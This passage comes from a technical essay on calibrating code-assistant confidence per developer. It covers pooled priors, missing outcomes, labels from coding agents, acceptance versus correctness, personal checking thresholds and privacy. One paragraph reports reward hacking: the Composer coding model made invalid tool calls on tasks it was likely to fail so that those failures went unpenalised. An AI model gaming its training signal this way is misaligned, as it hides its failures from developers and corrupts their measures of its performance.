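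| τ | Population mean | Stable developer, 500 suggestions | Changing developer, any length of log | Most the log can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.0 | 1.9 | 4.5 | 72 stable suggestions |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 131 stable suggestions |
| 0.03 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 190 stable suggestions |

The error stops falling because old suggestions lose relevance as fast as new ones arrive. A changing developer's personal rate therefore never reaches 90% of the possible gain over the population mean. The limit is about 80% with τ = 0.10 and 63% with τ = 0.05.

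The best estimate for a developer who changes over time also keeps some weight on the population mean, however long the log becomes. With τ = 0.05, that weight should be about 22% of the total, and each suggestion should count for 99.4% as much as the one after it.

### What survives a new model

A new code model can change the meaning of every confidence score. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the code editor Cursor can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, every five hours. Averaged over day and night, a programmer in the Copilot study saw about five suggestions in that time, far too few to fit a new personal calibration map to each version.

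The population map needs refitting after any substantial change, including changes outside the model. If a filter like JetBrains's raises acceptance from 26% to 39%, the old map's predictions will be 13 points too low on average. With thousands of users, an engineer can correct this quickly because every user's data helps estimate the new intercept and slope.

A user's deviation from the population map may last longer. A developer who accepted the old model's suggestions more readily than most will probably do the same with the new one's. The slope deviation is less likely to carry over, because it depends on how the model's scores relate to that person's work.

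The value of the old log depends on r, the correlation between users' deviations before and after the update. Even if the old log gives a user's previous deviation exactly, it predicts the new one with a variance of τ²·(1 − r²). That is as accurate as

k·r²/(1 − r²)

suggestions from the new model. With the intercept's k of 21, the old log is worth 7 new suggestions if r is 0.5, 37 if r is 0.8 and 194 if r is 0.95. An engineer can estimate r from users who were active before and after an earlier update, then shrink each old deviation by that factor.

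There is some evidence that people's habits persist between sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from 589 users of public code repositories. A language model assigned each session to one of four types of user, such as "expert nitpicker" or "vague requester". On average, 74.5% of a user's sessions matched that user's most frequent type. But 22% of users contributed only one session, which always matches. If the average includes them, the figure for everybody else is about 67%, and even that overstates consistency because the most frequent type is calculated from the same sessions.

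### Hidden suggestions leave no outcome

When an assistant hides a suggestion, the log doesn't record whether the developer would have kept it. If the estimate for that developer is too low, the filter hides more suggestions, which leaves fewer outcomes to correct the estimate, and the error can become permanent.

For example, suppose an assistant ignores the confidence score and hides every suggestion from any developer whose shrunken acceptance rate is below 20%. With τ = 0.10, a new user's shrunken rate falls to 19.6% after six straight dismissals, and the suggestions stop. A developer whose true rate is 26% has a 16% chance of dismissing the first six. Later runs of dismissals can also trigger the cutoff, so about 43% of such developers would eventually lose all suggestions, although their true rate is well above the threshold. A filter that uses the score would hide only some suggestions,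 but the same problem would affect those.

Mozannar and colleagues propose a keyboard shortcut that reveals a hidden suggestion. This helps the user but gives a biased sample, because people will press it mainly when they want help. Showing a small random share of the suggestions that the filter would hide, such as 5%, gives better data. Each outcome from that 5% then gets a weight of 20 when the engineer estimates the rate for all suggestions, because it represents 20 suggestions that the filter would hide.

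Those large weights make the estimate noisier. At the Copilot filter's more cautious setting, about 80 of a programmer's 316 suggestions would be hidden, and random display would reveal four of them. The effective-sample-size formula then treats the 240 visible outcomes as equivalent to only 54. This is too low because the formula assumes every outcome is equally noisy, whereas developers dismiss nearly all of the hidden suggestions, so those outcomes vary less. Allowing for this raises the figure to about 136. Four outcomes from one person provide very little information about how hidden suggestions differ from visible ones, so an engineer can also pool the random displays from all users.

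Reweighting matters most when a filter uses information that the calibration map lacks. If the filter uses only the confidence score, the suggestions shown at a given score are representative of all suggestions at that score, and the only difficulty is extending the map to scores that the developer never sees. JetBrains' filter also uses typing speed and the surrounding code, so the suggestions it shows at a given score may be better than those it hides.

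Outcomes can also be missing because of what users do. Baumann and colleagues' dataset leaves out sessions in which the developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, because the logging tool saves a session only with a code commit. The recorded sessions have an average success rating of 73 out of 100. If abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and were rated zero, the average would be 59.

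Missing outcomes are more dangerous when the code model itself is trained on the logged data. Jackson and colleagues at Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures. A calibration map fitted to the earlier data would also have missed these failures.

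### Coding agents produce different labels

A developer responds to every suggestion an autocompletion tool shows, but reviews an agent's work less often and in larger pieces. According to Anthropic, the user in a typical Claude Code session sends about four prompts, and each leads to about ten actions by the agent.

Permission requests could supply many labels, but each one carries little information. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Information about the intercept is proportional to p(1 − p), so one decision about a plan provides about eight times as much information as one decision about a permission request. If users' intercepts have a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases, k is 17 for plans and 137 for permission requests.

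Approvals may not reflect much judgement either. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so much of the variation in approvals may come from fatigue.

Automatic approval removes these labels. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, with an automated check replacing the user's approval. Before then, a quarter of interactive sessions already started with permission requests switched off. Where users can choose, they probably keep manual approval for work they trust the agent with less, so the remaining approvals are also a biased sample.

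Interruptions and complaints still carry some information. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. A rate near one half is ideal for estimating an intercept, but the pushback labels came from a language model, which agreed with human labels on 79% of a test sample. If its errors are equally common in both directions, about three of these labels carry as much information as one perfect label, which raises k from 16 to 48.

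Interventions may become rarer as agents improve. Anthropic reports that the average number per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. At the lower rate, collecting the same number of interventions would take about 64% more sessions.

Retained code is another possible label, and Cursor already uses it to judge new versions of Composer. In *SWE-chat*, 59% of the lines that agents wrote survived into the developers' commits. Counting each line as a separate observation would greatly exaggerate the evidence, because developers often keep or discard whole blocks. If the correlation ρ between lines in a commit is 0.5, 500 lines from one commit carry about as much information as two independent lines. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes the extreme case, in which all members of a group are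 identical and measuring more than one adds no information.

Agents can also offer advice unprompted, and developers' responses depend on the timing. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, gave 15 professional developers an assistant that offered unprompted advice on code quality. It made 229 offers in five days, or about three per developer per day. Developers engaged with 52% of the offers that followed a commit, but dismissed 62% of those that came after they had declined an edit. If a personal calibration map ignored timing, a developer's habit of committing often could look like a general openness to advice.

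### How long is the wait?

The number of weeks needed to reach n = k is k divided by the number of effective labels per week. For completions, with k = 21 and ρ = 0.05, the average Copilot user in the study would get there in about two and a half days, while the average JetBrains device would take about five months.

For agents, assume that a developer has ten sessions a week with four turns each, that ρ is again 0.05, and that users' intercepts have a standard deviation of 0.5 for every kind of label. Nobody has measured that spread for agents, so the waiting times are only illustrative:

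| Label | k | Effective labels per week | Weeks to reach k |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interrupts a turn (5% of turns) | 84 | 35 | 2.4 |
| User pushes back, as judged by a language model | 48 | 35 | 1.4 |
| User keeps a session's finished work (60% of sessions) | 17 | 10 | 1.7 |
| User approves a plan (61% of plans) | 17 | 1.7 | 10 |
| User approves an action, with automatic approval on | 137 | 0 | Never |

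The figure for plans assumes one plan per six sessions, the rate at which agents in *SWE-chat* presented finished plans. A developer who plans every task would reach k much sooner.

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer without supervision. Feedback would then be "less frequent but also crisper" because the user would judge a complete result. A graded judgement can carry more information than a yes or no, but only if results often fall between the extremes. If a developer keeps or discards one finished piece of work per day, reaching a k of 17 takes about three and a half working weeks. At one piece per week it takes 17 weeks, and the provider may well replace the model in that time.

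The developer's history of accepting or rejecting code completions could shorten that 17-week wait. If readiness to accept completions has a correlation of 0.5 with readiness to keep an agent's work, a long completion log provides about as much information as six agent labels, which would otherwise take six weeks to collect.

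## Does matching a user's acceptances give that user the right level of trust?

Completion logs record whether a developer accepted a suggestion, and most labels available for coding agents are similar. A personal map fitted to these labels estimates the probability that this user will accept a suggestion. The right level of trust depends instead on the probability that the suggestion is correct in this user's code.

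Suppose Carla and Dan both receive suggestions that are correct 60% of the time. Carla accepts 90% of hers and Dan accepts 30% of his. If the confidence score barely predicts what either of them will accept, Carla's map will show her about 90% for every suggestion, and Dan's will show him about 30%. Both maps are well calibrated for acceptance, but they misstate the chance that the code is correct by 30 percentage points. Each map has an expected Brier score of 0.33 against correctness, compared with 0.24 for showing both users 60%.

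Carla accepts 90 of every 100 suggestions but only 60 are correct, so at least a third of the code she accepts is wrong. A display of 90% gives her no reason to slow down. If she responds by accepting half of the suggestions she now rejects, her acceptance rate rises to 95%, and the next update of her map raises the display to 95% too. Even if Dan accepts only correct code, he is discarding half of the correct suggestions, and a display of 30% would confirm his doubts.

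*How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) proposes measuring trust more directly, by asking users how often they expect the model to produce an acceptable result and subtracting the actual rate. If Carla expects 85%, she overestimates the model by 25 points. The paper also suggests testing separately whether users overrate their own ability to spot errors, which would call for a different remedy.

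### How closely acceptance follows correctness

Acceptance would be a good substitute for correctness if developers could reliably recognise correct code. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested this with 86 Python programmers, who each judged ten assertions (short checks that a function's output should pass). They recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

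If Carla and Dan's colleagues judged suggestions this well, they would accept 74% of the correct ones and 51% of the incorrect ones. If 60% of all suggestions were correct, 69% of the accepted ones would be correct, so acceptance is only weak evidence of correctness. Even an engineer who knew both error rates exactly would need about 18 accept-or-reject decisions to learn as much about the share of correct suggestions as from one reliable test result. These figures are only a rough guide, because judging an assertion differs from judging a completion.

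How carefully people read also affects what they accept. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, all but one had accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Only a quarter read every line thoroughly before running it, and the more careful readers reported fewer such bugs (a correlation of −0.53). These are self-reports, but they suggest that a high acceptance rate can be a sign of light checking. A user's confidence doesn't help much in identifying who checks. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that researchers' confidence in evaluating AI code was unrelated to the number of checking methods they reported, but rose with their confidence in the tool.

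Acceptance can also be a poor guide to how useful a model is. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned most of their 243 participants to one of several models or to no AI help, and timed them on short coding tasks. Participants accepted 5% of completions from CodeLlama-34b and 9% from the smaller CodeLlama-7b. But the larger model, with its completion and chat versions combined, cut the average task time of 400 seconds by 64, while the smaller one added 10. Neither the gap in acceptance nor the 64-second saving was statistically significant, so the reversal may be partly chance. The larger model's accepted completions were also more likely to remain in the code over the next minute, which fits the timings better than the acceptance rates do.

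### Kept code is not always good code

Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion only to read it with proper formatting. Checking whether they later keep the code corrects this one fault of using acceptance as a measure. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, followed 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers, who abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes. The researchers included only completions they could match to later versions of a file, so the figure for all accepted code may differ.

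Retention still depends on how closely the user looks. Baumann and colleagues compared sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code with sessions in which the developer and the agent both contributed. Developers kept 65% of the agent's lines in the first kind of session and 56% in the second, but an automated security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines in the first kind and 0.15 in the second. The projects and tasks may have differed too, but a calibration map fitted to retention would still give higher probabilities to the sessions with more security problems.

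Over longer periods, the result depends on the tool and the method. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) found that code written with human-supervised tools lasted longer than human-written code in 24 of 44 versions of the analysis. Most of that difference came from GitHub Copilot. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, the study found no reliable difference, but it could only have detected one of roughly threefold or more. Code can also survive because nobody has needed to look at it again, so its survival is weak evidence that it is correct.

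### Does a displayed signal change what developers rely on?

A probability of correctness helps only if it directs attention to the right code. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three tasks, each with a flawed completion to repair. One version of the tool highlighted the tokens to which the code model gave the lowest probability, another highlighted the tokens that programmers were most likely to edit, and a third had no highlights. To identify likely edits, the researchers had earlier asked six people to correct each completion and selected the tokens that at least four of them changed. Both kinds of highlight covered about the same amount of text.

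| Measure | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a 10-minute limit | 9.28 minutes | 9.58 minutes | 8.61 minutes |
| Unit tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Other tokens left unchanged | 79% | 81% | 87% |

Participants finished significantly faster when the tool highlighted likely edits than when it highlighted improbable tokens. The advantage over no highlights was only marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Participants also changed far more of the tokens highlighted as likely edits, though partly because those tokens were wrong, whereas an improbable token is often just one of several good names for a variable.

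The successful highlights came from six other people's corrections on the same three tasks, so a general tool would do less well. They are still encouraging for a pooled signal, because the six had unit tests and instructions to make the code work, and their edits helped programmers whose own habits the tool had no data on.

An interface can also slow people down. *HiLDe* (2025) describes an assistant that shows alternatives at important points in the generated code. Participants using it considered suggestions for more than twice as long before accepting them as they did with an ordinary assistant. They also took about 30% longer to finish the task, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

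Extra information can increase confidence without improving judgement. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, comments explaining the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. Average confidence was 3.99 out of 5 with no comment and 4.25 with poor comments, which led to worse judgements than accurate comments did. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that explanations changed 34 participants' trust in AI reviews and how often they agreed with those reviews. More agreement is an improvement only when the AI is right, so a test of displayed confidence should count correct and incorrect acceptances separately.

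None of these experiments showed people a probability fitted to their own acceptances, so the feedback loop in Carla's case is a plausible risk that nobody has yet measured. A direct test would randomly show developers an acceptance probability, a correctness probability or neither, and include some suggestions with known errors.

### What only the user can judge

Acceptance still provides information that tests can't. A function can pass every test and still be in the wrong style, solve a problem the developer has already solved, or interrupt their thinking. Mozannar and colleagues found that participants were 3 to 10 times more likely to accept a completion if they had requested it. Jiang and colleagues found that accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had longer gaps between suggestions, and some developers at the company complained that frequent suggestions broke their concentration.

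Acceptance is close to the right target for deciding whether to interrupt a developer, because even a correct suggestion takes up the developer's time if they ignore it. Cursor reports that a completion model trained on its users' responses made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

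The same training could favour suggestions that are easy to accept, such as very short ones. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 20% rise in accepted and retained characters and a 12% rise in the acceptance rate. Counting retained characters gives credit for longer useful suggestions, but it still measures what users keep, not whether the code is correct.

### One probability for interrupting, another for trust

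An assistant can estimate both acceptance and correctness. The acceptance model would be personal and partially pooled, as in the earlier sections. The correctness model would be trained on test results, reverted changes and code reviews from all users, with the kind of code as an input. Its estimate could differ between a Python script and a Rust library, much as Lin and colleagues fit different maps to different clusters of problems. The estimate would not rise because a particular user accepts many suggestions.

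The decision to show a suggestion needs both estimates. Let a be the probability that the user accepts it, and c the probability that it is correct if they do. If a correct suggestion saves V seconds, an accepted error costs L seconds and reading takes t seconds, showing the suggestion is worthwhile when

a·(c·V − (1 − c)·L) > t

The earlier Copilot example had a reading time of 4 seconds and a saving of 20, which gave an acceptance threshold of 20%. Suppose that each accepted error loses the user a minute and, for simplicity, that Carla and Dan are no better than chance at telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. If a suggestion is 90% likely to be correct, accepting it saves 12 seconds on average, so the assistant should show it to anyone with more than a one-in-three chance of accepting it, which includes Carla but not Dan. If a suggestion is only 60% likely to be correct, accepting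 it loses 12 seconds on average, so the assistant should show it to neither. A filter based on acceptance alone would show this second suggestion to both, and Carla would lose about 15 seconds on average each time.

Any confidence shown with a suggestion should come from the correctness estimate. The editor could still use the acceptance estimate to choose between styles or decide how often to make suggestions.

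Good correctness labels are harder to collect than acceptances because developers normally run tests only on code they have accepted. In the example based on Kaufman and Murali's figures, a map fitted to that code would give a suggestion the user has yet to judge a 69% chance of being correct instead of 60%. If the project has suitable tests, the provider could correct this by running them in the background on a random sample of dismissed suggestions.

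Edits and reverts are also ambiguous. In Liang and colleagues' data, 56% of the recorded edits changed what the code did. Some probably fixed mistakes, while others may have followed a change of plan. An engineer could weight the clearest outcomes, such as a failed test or a reviewer's bug report, more heavily than a later edit.

Correctness may really differ between users, especially with agents, because some users describe their tasks more clearly than others. The correctness model could include a small, partially pooled deviation for each user, fitted only to test results and reviews. Since these labels are scarce, most users' estimates would stay close to the shared one for a long time.

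### A personal threshold

Even if two people should see the same probability, they may need to act on it differently. Checking takes longer for some people, and mistakes cost more in some projects. If a check takes t minutes, finds an existing error with probability d and so avoids a loss of L minutes, it is worthwhile when the probability of correctness is below

1 − t/(d·L)

Here are four illustrative cases:

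| Developer and project | Time to check | Chance of finding an error | Cost of a missed error | Check below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, prototype | 0.5 minutes | 80% | 5 minutes | 87.5% |
| Experienced, payment system | 0.5 minutes | 80% | 100 minutes | 99.4% |
| Newcomer, prototype | 2 minutes | 50% | 5 minutes | 20% |
| Newcomer, payment system | 2 minutes | 50% | 100 minutes | 96% |

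If a suggestion is 90% likely to be correct, both developers should check it in the payment code, and neither needs to check it in the prototype. At 80%, the experienced developer should check it in the prototype too. The newcomer's threshold for the prototype is low because their manual check is slow and misses half of the errors, not because newcomers should trust the code more. Running tests or asking a colleague would be a better use of their time.

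Showing the experienced developer a lower probability might produce the same behaviour, but that number would no longer match the share of suggestions that are correct. It would also mislead the developer in any other decision, such as whether to run more tests. A separate threshold keeps the probability meaningful and can change as soon as the developer opens a different project. It also needs no acceptance history, because the user or team can set it directly.

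Developers seem to want adjustable thresholds. Participants in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study asked for them, as did the developers Koohestani and colleagues interviewed. But someone like Carla might set her threshold so low that warnings never appear, and one learned from her acceptances would be too low as well. For sensitive code, a team could set a minimum threshold that individuals can raise but not lower.

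Rathnasuriya and Yang recommend evaluating confidence signals in settings that differ in how harmful it is to accept wrong code and how much checking is possible. The main test would be whether the system lets fewer faulty programs through without deferring on everything or checking without limit. A personal threshold should be tested the same way, since a team could also reduce faulty acceptances by checking every line.

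### Heavy users can dominate the common map

Partial pooling benefits people unequally. Light users' calibration maps stay close to the population map, so its accuracy matters most to them, but they supply the fewest records for fitting it.

Suppose a tenth of users supply 70% of the suggestions. These heavy users accept 35% and everyone else accepts 20%. The population rate then depends on whether each suggestion or each user counts equally:

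| Weighting | Population rate | Error for heavy users | Error for light users |
|---|---|---|---|
| By record | 30.5% | 4.5 points too low | 10.5 points too high |
| By user | 21.5% | 13.5 points too low | 1.5 points too high |

Which method scores better depends on whether the average is taken over suggestions or over people. Averaged over suggestions, these errors add 0.005 to the Brier score with weighting by record and 0.013 with weighting by user. Averaged over people, they add 0.010 with weighting by record and 0.002 with weighting by user. A provider that reports only the average over suggestions could therefore choose a map that is worse for nine users in ten.

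With partial pooling, weighting by user is usually the better starting point. Heavy users soon have enough data to move away from the common map, and nobody knows on the first day whether a new user will become a heavy one. Giving every user equal weight would make the estimate noisier, because a user with one suggestion would count as much as one with 500. A hierarchical model offers a middle course by weighting each user in proportion to n/(n + k), where n is the user's number of suggestions. With a k of 21, a user with 500 suggestions counts about five times as much as one with five, instead of 100 times.

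That compromise is still biased towards heavy users if, as here, they accept more. To correct for this, an engineer can estimate how acceptance varies with activity, then average the result over the kinds of people who start using the tool. The engineer should also report results separately for light and heavy users. A pooled correctness model especially helps light users, because it can give them a useful probability before they have accepted or rejected anything.

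### What the common prior needs from users

A shared acceptance map needs little data from each person. The provider can estimate the population map and the variances from the confidence score, the outcome and an identifier that links one user's records, without seeing the code itself. Each device could also keep its user's deviation from the population map and send only the summaries needed to update the common values.

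Learning whether code is correct requires more sensitive information, such as test results, later changes and the type of code. Public research datasets show how much work it takes to share the code and conversations themselves. Baumann and colleagues used only public repositories whose developers had opted in to session logging, and removed names, contact details and credentials from the text. Liang and colleagues used two automated tools to remove personal information from their code. People who opt in may differ from other users, so a prior learned from them may not suit everyone else.

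Promises to customers can prevent a provider from pooling some data. When GitHub (2024) offered companies Copilot models trained on their own code, it said it would use a customer's data to improve only that customer's model and would not share the data with others. Under a similar promise, a provider could not add a company's acceptance logs to a common prior without further permission. The company could still use a prior learned from other customers, though that prior might fit its developers less well.

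A team's average acceptance rate can reveal one person's rate. If the average across ten people is 26%, and it rises to 27% when an eleventh joins, the newcomer's rate must be 37%, provided that nobody else's has changed. A manager might use that figure to judge the newcomer's work, although it is a poor measure of how good the code is.

Differential privacy limits such leaks by adding random noise to published figures. In a common version, the noise needed to hide any one person's effect on an average rate is about 1/(N·ε), where N is the number of people and a smaller ε gives stronger protection. With ε = 1, the noise is about 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 users but 10 points for a team of ten. A large provider can therefore protect its users this way and still publish a population rate with almost no loss of accuracy, but a small team's average would be nearly useless as a prior.
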